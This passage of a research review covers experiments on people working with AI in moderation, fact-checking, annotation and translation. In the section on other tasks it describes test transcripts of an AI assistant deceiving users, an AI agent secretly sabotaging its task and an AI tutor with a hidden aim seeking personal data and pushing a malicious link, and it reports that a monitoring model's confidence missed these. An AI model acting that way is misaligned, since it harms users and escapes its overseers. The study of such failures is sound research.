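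### The effect of practice

The study's best result was 91.3% accuracy on all 1,918 sentences. Participants judged the hard sentences by majority vote, using search results and quotations, and the model decided the rest. Jain and colleagues attribute the difference from the 89.3% achieved with unaided participants to the quotations, but accept that practice could have contributed. The unaided figure came from the first round, before anyone had practised, while people from earlier rounds could take part again in the aided round.

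A later round made the comparison fairer by having participants from the same pool, by now more experienced, do the task with and without help. Unaided, they scored 74.1% on the 280 hard sentences, compared with 67.3% for the earlier unaided group. With the model deciding the other sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3% when people worked unaided and 90.5% when they had quotations, so most of the apparent benefit of the quotations had disappeared. Showing practised participants everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences to 70.0%, significantly worse than with no help.

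Routing was more reliable than assistance. Sending the hard sentences to people improved on the model's accuracy in both rounds, whereas the best form of assistance mainly helped people who were new to the task, so a professional moderator might gain less from it than these results first suggest.

### Other tasks, and models that are confidently wrong

Routing by confidence depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether that holds more widely in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using GPT-5-mini and more than 420 participants from Prolific. The questions included factual searches, science problems, comprehension of long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. For the transcripts, participants judged whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious, which is closer to moderation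 than most laboratory tasks.

The model answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly, and the participants' majority vote was correct on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the model alone. Unlike the DeepMind study, this one set its thresholds on separate questions, which makes it a stricter test. The gain was small partly because the participants were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have reached only about 78%.

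The model's confidence also did not show which questions those were. On the deception transcripts, it separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. In one set, where an AI agent might be secretly sabotaging its task, the model was wrong about 40% of the time and still confident. A platform that sent only low-confidence cases to moderators would have missed these errors, and adjusting the threshold would not have helped.

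In transcripts of an AI tutor with a hidden aim, people caught attempts to coax out personal information that the model missed, but they missed suspicious links that the model flagged. The researchers suggest that routing cases by type might work better than routing them by confidence, for example by sending suspected manipulation to people and suspicious links to software. They haven't tested this, and the pattern comes from a small number of transcripts.

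They also tried two ways of helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. In one, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the model broke the question into subtasks, about nine on average, and answered each one. It passed the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80% to a participant, then combined all the answers into one. The table gives the results for 122 test questions.

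| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People who saw the top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| People given subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Model alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

Seeing the model's top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as over-reliance, but the figures don't quite establish it. People who saw wrong answers did no worse than people who saw none, so the suggestions did not measurably mislead them. The confidence intervals of the two gains also overlap.

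More worryingly, participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. They were therefore only slightly able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was almost the same as the model's. They also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. A moderator who sees two possible policy violations in order of likelihood might do the same.

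Subtasks avoided this problem because participants mostly supplied their own answers to the parts they received, but on average subtasks didn't help. Results varied widely between tasks. On 20 factual searches, the subtask method got 11 right by majority vote, compared with 9 for unaided people and 6 for the model. Such questions often chain together several facts that a person can look up separately. The method got all 17 deception transcripts wrong.

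In one transcript, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model divided this conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None of the subtasks was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, and dividing the work helps only if someone still has to answer that original question. Moderation could fail in the same way if software divided a long thread into separate comments and a person checked only the doubtful ones, because harassment can consist of many comments that are individually harmless.

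### Automating confident cases or advising on everything

A platform could instead show people its software's assessment of every post and let them make all the decisions. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) compared this with letting the software decide the cases on which it is confident. In July 2024, 1,501 people recruited through Prolific each judged 30 statements as true or false. The statements came from a database based on Wikipedia, in which 65.4% were true. Participants saw each statement with a probability that it was true, which the researchers derived from OpenAI's GPT-4o and adjusted to match how often such statements were true.

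There are too many possible designs to test one by one, so the researchers estimated a curve from which they could predict the results of many. Let *x* be the probability that the tool shows people, and let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements with that probability that people classify correctly. Someone who simply followed the tool would be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), for example 80% of the time when *x* is 0.8. Comparing this with *V*(*x*) shows whether the person or the tool should decide. At *x* = 0.5, where the tool is no use, people were right 62% of the time. They were more accurate than the tool when *x* was between about 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, they would have done better to follow it.

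The curve also determines how much the tool should reveal. It predicts that people would classify 67.3% of statements correctly if they saw only the overall share of true statements, 65%. If the tool instead sorted the same statements into three groups and showed the share of true statements in each (24%, 57% and 81%), people would classify 73%, 64% and 79% of them correctly, or 73.2% on average.

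The extra information helps because the curve is approximately convex, meaning it sags in the middle. People's average accuracy at two different probabilities is therefore at least as high as their accuracy at the average probability, so merging cases with different probabilities never improves accuracy. The best rule is to show the exact probability. If the curve had another shape, hiding some predictions could be better, for instance if confident predictions made people stop checking. Participants did spend about 40% less time on a statement when the tool rated it as certainly true than when *x* was 0.5, but this did not change the best rule.

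| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities | 73.2% |
| Tool decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| People decide everything | The exact probability | 73.5% |
| Tool decides confident cases, people the rest | One probability for all remaining cases | 74.8% |
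| Tool decides confident cases, people the rest | The exact probability | 75.1% |

Automating the cases where the tool is confident should therefore do 1.6 points better than showing people its predictions for every case. Once those cases are automated, showing people the predictions for the rest adds only 0.3 points, because people learn little from a probability near 50%.

The researchers tested these predictions on new participants in September 2024, using every policy in the table except full automation. All five results were within 1.6 points of the predicted accuracy. Automation with advice performed best, but not significantly better than automation without advice. Where people had to decide everything, advice helped significantly, and showing the probability as one of three levels worked about as well as showing the exact figure. This is useful for platforms that must keep a person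 in every decision, because a traffic light is easier to understand than a percentage.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how it is worded or how the tool produced it. That is unlikely to be exactly true, but the second experiment suggests it was close enough here. The analysis also counts both kinds of error equally. A platform that considers a missed threat far worse than a wrongly removed joke would need a different curve and might automate different cases.

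Participants failed to follow the tool's confident assessments mainly because they were too sure of their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants gave about the right weight to the tool's assessment but too much to their own information.

This result is compatible with the DeepMind study's because the two studies looked at different cases. People under-used GPT-4o where it was confident and usually right, while the DeepMind participants over-relied on a model that was right only 60.5% of the time. The GPT-4o participants also saw only a percentage, which gave them no argument to follow, while the DeepMind participants saw written reasoning with citations, which can persuade people of something false. Both results are evidence against giving every case the same kind of advice.

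### Letting moderators decide where to trust a model

In the experiments above, the model's confidence determined which cases it handled. In conditional delegation, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2022, moderators instead write rules about where a model can act alone. Their randomised experiment used two sets of comments, one similar to the model's training data and one different. The second set matters because a model can remain confident on unfamiliar material, where its confidence is less reliable. The results suggested that people's rules could improve on the performance of the model alone.

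A rule that only restricts a model can raise its precision, but can never make it catch more violations. In the earlier example, a tool flags 670 of 10,000 posts, including 180 of the 200 violations. Suppose a moderator's rules cover 150 of the flagged posts, of which 120 are violations, and the software removes only those 150. Precision rises from 27% to 80%, but the share of violations caught falls from 90% to 60%.

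People could review the other 520 flagged posts, but only 60 of those, or about one in nine, are violations, compared with more than one in four in the original queue. Whenever software handles the clear violations, whether rules or confidence scores select them, the moderators' queue gets shorter but a larger share of its flags are wrong, which teaches people to dismiss flags.

A moderator can read a rule, explain it to a colleague and withdraw it when the community's language changes. These accuracy figures don't measure that advantage over a threshold on a confidence score, which doesn't show which posts it will affect.

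### What laboratory designs leave out

Violations are far more common in these experiments than on real platforms. About a third of the statements that Agarwal and colleagues used were false, and about two-thirds of the deception transcripts in the cross-task study were actually deceptive. The experiments therefore can't show how many violations people miss when nearly every post is acceptable, or how people respond to a tool whose flags are mostly false alarms.

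The experiments are also short. Half of Agarwal's first group finished within 44 minutes, including the training, and participants in the cross-task study worked for at most an hour. The DeepMind sessions lasted up to three hours. Moderators work whole shifts, often on violent or abusive material, and may have to work at a set speed. Tired reviewers might rely more on the AI's verdicts than fresh ones, but none of these experiments tested this.

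It is also unclear how far results from online workers apply to paid moderators. In the 2026 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants, which might suggest that professionals would benefit more. In the DeepMind study, however, participants benefited less as they gained experience, which suggests the opposite. The kinds of skill involved may differ, and only experiments with working moderators could show which result applies to them.

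What people gain from experience also depends on feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 average and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. A typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases with no practice. When people saw AI explanations without feedback, the human-AI teams scored 0.31 below the better of the person or the AI alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the teams scored 0.30 above it, although the uncertainty range included no gain.

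None of those experiments randomly assigned feedback, so something else about them may explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every statement, and people still gave too little weight to the tool when it was confident. But they saw only a probability, without explanations that could help them learn when the tool was likely to fail. Moderators have less opportunity to learn than either group, because they are likely to hear about their mistakes late, through a quality check or an appeal, and never to hear about most of them.

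Facts are also easier to check than rules are to apply. Even so, when Agarwal and colleagues reviewed 50 of the statements they used, they disagreed with the database's label on three and found too little information to judge another three. Errors at that rate matter when the policies being compared differ by a point or two. Moderators must often decide whether a remark is a joke or a threat. The reference judgement is even less certain in those cases, and no web search will find a quotation that settles it. The one form of help that worked well in the DeepMind study may therefore have no equivalent for such posts.

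The models in these experiments are no longer the best available. Agarwal and colleagues used their curve to estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller share than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything.

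This estimate assumes that people would be as accurate on the new model's uncertain cases as they were on the old model's. They may be less accurate, because those cases would no longer include the easier statements that GPT-4o was uncertain about. People would then add even less accuracy on a task like this one. This conclusion may not apply to all moderation, because GPT-5-mini's confidence on the deception transcripts did not indicate which of its answers were wrong.

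## Experiments on bias in moderators' judgements

Since accuracy scores don't reveal bias, researchers test for it by changing a detail that should not affect the decision, such as the length of a complaint, and checking whether the decision changes. They don't need a reference judgement to do this, so the method is useful for disputes where nobody can say for certain who is right. However, it shows only that people responded to the detail, not which of their two decisions was better.

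### Disputes between customers and merchants

Dianping is a Chinese platform for reviewing restaurants, hotels and other local businesses. When a merchant and a customer argue over a review, other users can vote on who is right. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) took 100 of these disputes. The voters had sided with the customer in half of them and with the merchant in the rest.

The researchers kept the core facts of each dispute and added one cue at a time, using ten kinds of cue to produce 1,900 altered disputes. In one dispute, a customer complained that a fashionable new bakery let in only a few people at a time, made them pay separately and sold mediocre bread. The merchant replied that the opening offers had drawn an unexpectedly large crowd, and that separate payment gave customers bigger discounts. In some versions, the merchant described the queueing system in technical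 jargon or added a web link with nothing behind it. In others, the customer threatened to denounce the shop online or mentioned that the lift was out of order, an irrelevant detail that made the complaint longer.

Fifty people, with an average age of 26, each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the customer. Nobody saw two versions of the same dispute. Half, chosen at random, judged unaided, and the other half saw a suggested verdict with reasons, which they believed came from an AI.

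On the original disputes, unaided participants did not lean significantly towards either party. Five of the ten cues then moved them towards the merchant. The last column of the table shows how likely a difference between the two groups at least as large as the observed one would be if the suggestions had no effect.

| Cue added | Unaided | With suggestions | Groups compared directly (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
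| A rule cited | Towards merchant | Towards merchant, stronger | 0.60 |
| A threat | Towards merchant | Towards merchant, weaker | 0.01 |
| An offer of compensation, or a request for it | Towards merchant | Towards merchant, slightly weaker | 0.11 |
| Technical jargon | Towards merchant | No clear effect | 0.51 |
| Extra length | Towards merchant | Towards merchant, slightly weaker | 0.31 |
| An empty link | No clear effect | Towards merchant | 0.92 |

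The other four cues had no clear effect in either group: a claim that other people agreed, a change in who spoke first, a change of tone and a comparison with alternatives.

Rules, threats and compensation helped the merchant, whether they appeared in the merchant's text or the customer's. Interviews with 15 of the participants suggest why. They thought a merchant could carry out a threat, but saw a customer's threat as just emotion. A merchant who offered compensation seemed sincere to them, while a customer who asked for a discount seemed opportunistic. They took jargon as an explanation when it came from a merchant and as showing off when it came from a customer.

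Some of these reactions may be reasonable. An offer of compensation is evidence of how the merchant treats customers, and a rule can be relevant if it exists. The empty link and the broken lift are better tests of bias because neither is evidence of who was right.

### What the suggestions changed

Suggestions made the most difference in disputes that contained a threat, where support for the customer was 12.1 percentage points higher among people who saw suggestions than among people who did not. In disputes with compensation, it was 6.4 points higher. With suggestions, jargon no longer had a significant effect. One participant said that the suggestion's list of disputed points let them compare the two arguments without being swayed by professional terms.

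Cited rules had the opposite effect. People who saw suggestions supported the merchant 8.3 points more often than unaided people, and chose "neutral" 8.5 points less often. Empty links had a significant effect only among people who saw suggestions. The links tended to help whichever party used them, although overall, judgements moved towards the merchant.

Li and colleagues conclude that AI assistance reduced four biases, strengthened one and introduced another, but their figures support this only weakly. A cue can be significant in one group and not in the other even if its effect is nearly the same in both. When the researchers compared the groups directly, only the result for threats was significant, and with ten cues tested, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one would appear significant by chance. The supposedly new bias from empty links is especially doubtful. The average effect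 of a link was only about 15% larger with suggestions than without them, and it became significant mainly because judgements in the group with suggestions varied less. Some of the *t*-values in the paper also don't match the effect sizes beside them, so the directions of the results are more reliable than their sizes.

The biases may also have been weaker because participants copied the suggestions. The suggestion for a dispute gave the same verdict whether or not the researchers had added a cue, so someone who always copied it would have judged both versions the same and shown no bias. Partial copying would also reduce the measured bias without making anyone think harder. Consistent with this, for all ten cues the gap between judgements of the original and altered disputes varied less in the group with suggestions. However, some participants said in interviews that they questioned the suggestions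 and kept to their own view when the two conflicted. The experiment can't determine how much copying and questioning the suggestions each contributed to the weaker biases.

It also can't show whether anyone became more accurate. Participants rated which party they supported, and greater support for customers is an improvement only if customers deserved it. Scoring the answers against the Dianping vote would not help much, since the suggestions came from the same vote.

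Suggestions gave reasons for the party they favoured, reasons against the other party, or both. Only reasons against the other party, given alone, had a significant effect. With them, support for the customer was 9.5 points higher on the altered disputes than on the originals, the reverse of the usual direction. Participants said that these reasons directly exposed a flaw in an argument, while reasons in favour mostly repeated what they already thought, and a mixture was too much to take in.

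This result is promising for tool designers, but it isn't clear why the overall shift favoured customers. Half of the suggestions sided with the merchant, so the criticism should have fallen on customers about as often as on merchants.

The researchers, not an AI, wrote the suggestions, using the Dianping voters' verdicts and the clearest and least emotional of their reasons. This kept the quality of the advice constant, but a real model would make mistakes, sometimes in confident language. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to good advice that they believe comes from an AI. No group saw the same advice attributed to a human, so the effect of the advice can't be separated from the effect of the label. The participants, mostly young and well educated, may resemble the volunteers who vote on Dianping, but they are less like professional moderators.

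### Telling annotators about dialect

A hint can also give a fact about the author without suggesting a verdict. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested this kind of hint on annotators, the people whose labels train moderation software. The researchers had found that annotators often labelled harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, and that software trained on those labels did the same. One classifier wrongly marked 46% of acceptable tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English that white Americans more often use. Perspective, a widely used tool from Google's parent company, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, though speakers of the dialect understand it as harmless. The equivalent sentence in general American English scored under 10%.

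Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then rated 1,351 tweets, with five workers for each tweet in each version of the task. One group of 110 saw only the tweet. A second group of 143 also read that an AI system had classified the tweet as African American English. A third group of 81 read that the tweet's author was probably Black. Workers in the second and third groups could tick a box if the AI's guess seemed wrong. The table gives the workers' answers for the tweets in African American English.

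| What workers saw | "Could be offensive to anyone": yes | "Offensive to me": yes |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both hints made workers significantly less likely to rate a tweet as offensive to anyone. Only the hint about race significantly affected whether workers said the tweet offended them personally.

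However, the hints came with instructions that told workers in both groups that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so it was useful to know the dialect or the author's identity. In effect, the researchers told workers which way to correct their ratings. Some may have reconsidered the tweets with better information, while others may just have followed the implied instruction. Sap and colleagues add that about three-quarters of the workers were white, and that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced their answers.

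Fewer "offensive" ratings also don't necessarily mean more accurate ones. The researchers chose the tweets to cover several categories of toxicity, so some of those in African American English were probably abusive, and their targets may well have been Black. If the hints made workers more lenient towards those tweets too, workers had raised their threshold for calling a tweet offensive without getting better at telling abuse from ordinary speech. The published averages don't separate harmless tweets from abusive ones, so they can't show whether this happened.

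No direct replication appears to have been published. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still relies on the 2019 experiment for the claim that information about dialect makes annotators less likely to call a tweet offensive. A single experiment with small groups of workers and leading instructions is a weak basis for changing how platforms moderate.

A later survey of the field, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), warns that information about the author can sometimes strengthen annotators' implicit biases. This is plausible because annotators differ. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, people who score higher on a scale of racist beliefs are more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Telling such a person that an author is Black might make them harsher, and an average over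 all workers could hide this effect. The problem is not limited to people with openly racist views. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), white annotators and liberal annotators rated tweets in African American English as slightly more racist than tweets that were merely vulgar, but Black annotators and conservative annotators did not.

A general instruction to be more lenient would also be wrong for some groups. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of the group a post targeted with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than insiders did, but rated content about Asians as less toxic. Hints that corrected the first difference might widen the second.

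The tool that gives the hint may have the same bias as the annotators it is supposed to correct. A platform can test for this before showing the tool's output to anyone. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes one such test, in which 19 models answered questions about 35 pairs of short texts. Each pair had the same content in standard American English and in African American English, so any difference in a model's answers is caused by the dialect.

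### Counterarguments for writers of Community Notes

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short Community Notes to add context to misleading posts. X displays a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. A writer who has considered the other side's objections might therefore write better notes. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, tested whether an AI could supply those objections.

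The researchers recruited 893 Americans through Prolific, 455 Democrats and 438 Republicans. Each participant read one of 40 partisan posts, wrote a note about it and received feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue against the note, support it with further arguments or merely rephrase it. They told about half of the participants that the feedback came from a human expert. Participants then had seven minutes to revise their notes. Another 1,354 people, half Democrats and half Republicans, rated the original and revised notes for helpfulness.

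Mohammadi and Yasseri report that feedback improved notes, and that counterarguments produced the largest gains among writers who engaged with them. They measured engagement by how similar the revised note was to the feedback. The more similar the two were, the more likely raters from both parties were to judge that the note had improved.

The result is quite different when all the writers are counted. Compared with plain rephrasing, counterarguments lowered the odds of a better outcome by nearly half as judged by Democrats and by about 28% as judged by Republicans, both statistically significant differences. Supportive feedback did not differ significantly from rephrasing. Comparing all the writers is more reliable because the researchers assigned the type of feedback at random, but the writers chose how much of it to use. Writers who are willing to take up an objection may be better at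 revising anyway.

Even among writers who engaged, it is uncertain whether counterarguments worked better than rephrasing. Improvement rose more steeply with engagement for counterarguments than for rephrasing, but the difference was not statistically significant for either group of raters.

Similarity is also a poor measure of engagement. A rephrased note closely resembles the original, so a writer who ignored the rephrasing and changed nothing would still get a high score. A writer who thought hard about a counterargument and rejected it might get a low score.

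On average, counterarguments did not help these writers, even though criticism was the form of advice that swayed people most on Dianping. This could be because the Dianping participants were judging a quarrel between strangers, while the note writers had just committed themselves to a position that the feedback challenged. Writers used less of the feedback when it contained counterarguments. This was equally true whether the post came from their own party or the other one, so they may have been defending their own text more than their party.

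If so, moderators might be more likely to resist an objection if they see it after deciding, because they then have a decision to defend. Neither experiment varied when moderators saw objections, so this is a guess.

The rephrased notes gave writers no new information, only their own point in other words and a chance to revise. This is close to simply asking them to look again, yet it worked at least as well as the other two kinds of feedback. No group revised without feedback, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the rephrasing helped or whether the extra time would have been enough.

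The raters judged helpfulness, and a note can seem helpful without being true. The writers were also paid, whereas real contributors are volunteers who often have strong political motives.

### Second looks and completed checks

One Dianping participant said links seemed trustworthy "given the verification by AI". Another reasoned that the merchant's claim must be more reliable because the AI had cited rules. But nobody had verified the links. The researchers had based the AI's suggestions on voters' comments about the original disputes, which did not contain the added cues. Li and colleagues say participants treated the advice as a "completed verification". This form of automation bias is difficult to prevent because the participants relied on a check that the tool's advice never mentioned.

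A list of suggested answers can have a similar effect, even when reviewers can reject every item. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts about vaccines and Covid-19 and chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five workers labelled each excerpt. Some saw no suggestions, some saw a written list of labels from GPT-4, and some saw its labels already highlighted on the form.

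A majority of workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did. Unanimous agreement with the model's labels rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Workers felt more confident with suggestions. They did not work faster or do worse on simple questions that tested whether they understood the task, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. Many of the suggestions were plausible, which may have made them easy to accept when several answers could be right.

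The suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show. Unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, and workers with a written list found it in 19. Researchers using the second set of labels would have reached a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

The same problem affects measurements of the tool itself. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The same model scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. A platform that measures its software against decisions made with that software's help will overestimate the software's accuracy.

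An AI label seems to matter less than the advice's content. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, workers found suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were labelled as coming from AI. In Mohammadi and Yasseri's study, writers used similar amounts of feedback whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI. Telling reviewers that a suggestion is machine-made is honest, but on this evidence it won't make them much more sceptical.

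How much of the question a hint answers probably matters more. The dialect label answered one small question and left the worker to decide whether the tweet was offensive. The worker could also check the label against the tweet and say if it seemed wrong. A note that the source text doesn't give an engineer's gender would work similarly for a post-editor. A highlighted label on a form answers the whole question, so the reviewer only has to leave it unchanged. Li and colleagues' suggested verdicts fall in between, since people could examine the reasons given, but already having a conclusion gave them less reason to do so.

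A hint should also show what the tool has not examined. If the suggestions on Dianping had included a note that nobody had opened the links, participants would have had less reason to trust them. Li and colleagues propose marking such items "to be verified" and showing where each piece of evidence came from, but they haven't tested either idea.

The most direct way to tell the two kinds apart would be to plant wrong hints and see who catches them, which none of these experiments did. The dialect experiment could be repeated with some deliberately wrong dialect labels, using tweets that speakers of African American English had already judged harmless or abusive. If the label prompts workers to look again, they should pass more of the harmless tweets, still object to the abusive ones and notice many of the wrong labels. If they treat the label as a completed check, they will become more lenient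 towards every tweet that carries it.

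## Experiments with translators shown error highlights

Post-editing leaves a fuller record of the reviewer's judgement than moderation does, because every change to the machine's text shows where the translator saw a problem. Researchers can compare what people change with and without highlights. To tell whether the changes are improvements, researchers also need to score the translations, which is difficult.

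### Scoring one sentence in two ways

Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, scores a translation by its errors. An expert marks each faulty stretch of text, called an error span, and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or punctuation, and a severity. In the version described in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), major errors are real mistakes of translation or grammar, and minor ones are smaller imperfections. The usual formula is:

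MQM score = −5 · (number of major errors) − 1 · (number of minor errors)

The 5 is a convention. *Experts, Errors, and Context* tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error.

Error Span Annotation, or ESA, leaves out the error categories. The annotator marks major and minor errors, then scores the whole segment, usually a sentence or short paragraph, from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Error Span Annotation* as a cheaper method that doesn't need MQM experts. They expected people to score more accurately with the errors already marked.

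One of their examples is the English sentence "I've entered the burrata dimension", which a machine translated into German as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben". "Eingegeben" means entered in the sense of typing something in. The right verb, "eingetreten", also needs the auxiliary "bin" instead of "habe". The ESA annotator marked both words and gave the sentence 70 out of 100. Under the MQM formula, the sentence would lose 2 points if both marks were minor errors and 10 if both were major. It would lose 1 or 5 if the annotator treated the mistake as a single error. The deduction for the same mistake can therefore range from 1 to 10 points, depending on how the annotator divides and grades it.

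Annotators do differ this much in practice. Kocmi and colleagues compared several teams' annotations of the same English-to-German translations. Their own MQM team found an average of 0.53 errors per segment, while the MQM team for WMT, an annual machine translation competition, had found 3.37. One ESA team marked 0.45 errors per segment and another marked 1.00, yet the second team gave the higher average score. When MQM annotators repeated their work two months later, they marked overlapping words in only about 30% of cases.

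Averages over many segments are much more stable. The ESA scores and the new MQM team's scores each ranked 74 of 78 pairs of translation systems in the same order as the WMT team's scores. The scores are therefore good enough to show which of two systems is better, but they are unreliable for judging whether a translator fixed a particular sentence.

The disagreement also makes it hard to measure how well error-detecting software works. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) tested two detectors, XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA-MQM, against three sets of human marks. The detectors found 81–85% of the errors in the set from WMT, but only 36–49% in a second set and 33–44% in a third, which highly skilled professionals had produced. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, likewise warn against judging detectors by one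 annotator's marks.

### The QE4PE experiment

*QE4PE*, by Sarti and colleagues, tested error highlights on professional translators in conditions close to their normal work. Of the 42 translators, six prepared one set of highlights, 24 did the main post-editing and 12 judged the results. Half of each group worked from English into Italian and half into Dutch. The main task used about 6,800 words of English text, half from Mastodon and Reddit posts and half from abstracts of medical papers. NLLB, an open translation model, produced the drafts.

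The post-editors worked in four conditions:

- Some saw no highlights.
- Some saw highlights from XCOMET-XXL, which had learned from human error marks.
- Some saw highlights where the translation system was itself uncertain. The researchers ran the system ten times with parts of its network randomly switched off, and marked the words whose probability varied most.
- Some saw highlights based on human consensus. Three other professionals had edited the text beforehand, and the researchers marked words as minor errors if two of them had changed them and as major errors if all three had.

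Each condition had only three translators per language. Sarti and colleagues used a trial round to sort them by speed and gave every condition one fast, one average and one slow translator. This balanced speed but not thoroughness, which varied a great deal.

They also chose documents in which XCOMET-XXL had found between 3 and 20 errors, so the results may not apply to drafts with almost none.

### Laying highlights over other people's edits

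Italian translators changed 5% of the text without highlights and between 12% and 16% with them, depending on the kind of highlight. Dutch translators changed less text with highlights (between 9% and 11%) than without them (14%).

These totals don't show whether highlights replaced translators' own judgement. If a translator changes a highlighted word, the highlight may have prompted the change, or the word may have been so clearly wrong that any translator would have changed it. To separate the two, Sarti and colleagues compared each set of highlights with the edits of translators who saw none, and called the resulting figures "projected". If these translators changed the same words as often as those who saw the highlights, the highlights had no visible effect on how often those words were changed.

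The table compares the two groups. The figures for unmarked text follow from ratios that the researchers report.

| Language and source of highlights | Marked text changed by people who saw the marks | Marked text changed by people who didn't | Unmarked text changed by people who saw the marks | Unmarked text changed by people who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, human consensus | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
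| Italian, trained model | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Italian, system's uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Dutch, human consensus | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, trained model | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |
| Dutch, system's uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |

All three kinds of highlight marked text that was more likely to need editing. Even people who never saw the highlights changed marked text 1.8 to 6 times as often as unmarked text, compared with about 1.2 times for highlights placed at random.

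In Italian, translators who saw highlights changed about twice as much of the marked text as those who didn't, and roughly three times as much of the unmarked text. If they had simply been following the marks, the extra changes should have fallen mainly on marked words. Seeing many highlights may have made them think the whole draft was poor, or the translators in those conditions may have been people who edit more anyway.

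In Dutch, highlighting words made almost no difference to how much translators edited them, but translators with highlights made a third to nearly a half fewer changes to the rest of the text. Automation bias would produce this pattern if translators relied on the highlights and skimmed everything else. The same pattern would appear if highlights saved them from tinkering with sentences that were already fine, and edit counts alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

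A more basic problem with both comparisons is how much individual translators varied. The three Dutch translators without highlights changed 2%, 10% and 19% of the medical text, and 7%, 18% and 32% of the social media posts. These differences are larger than those between conditions, so swapping one translator for another could have changed the result. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain why the results for the two languages went in opposite directions, but with so few people, chance seems at least as likely.

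The projection method itself is sound and takes little work, and it would also suit moderation. A platform could match its flags to decisions by moderators who never saw them. It would need to have far more than three people in each group or compare each person's work with and without flags.

### Speed, quality and planted errors

Sarti and colleagues compared translators' own speeds with and without highlights by having everyone post-edit a few more documents without them at the end. On medical texts, two-thirds of the translators who had used highlights were slower with them, some taking twice as long. The same proportion were faster with highlights on social media posts, by up to three times. No kind of highlight made people consistently faster. There was a significant effect in Italian in a statistical model of editing times. The researchers describe it as faster editing, but the positive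 coefficients in their table seem to mean that editing took longer.

Scores on the 0–100 scale differed little between conditions. Post-editing brought most segments close to the maximum with or without highlights, which left little room for a difference.

The error counts vary more. The twelve judges marked errors in the machine's draft and every edited version of 148 segments. The table gives the average number of errors per version.

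| Version | Italian: major | Italian: minor | Dutch: major | Dutch: minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 55 | 95 | 39 | 95 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 79 | 24 | 77 |
| Edited with human consensus | 6 | 38 | 32 | 88 |
| Edited with trained model | 28 | 71 | 30 | 104 |
| Edited with system's uncertainty | 42 | 77 | 18 | 66 |

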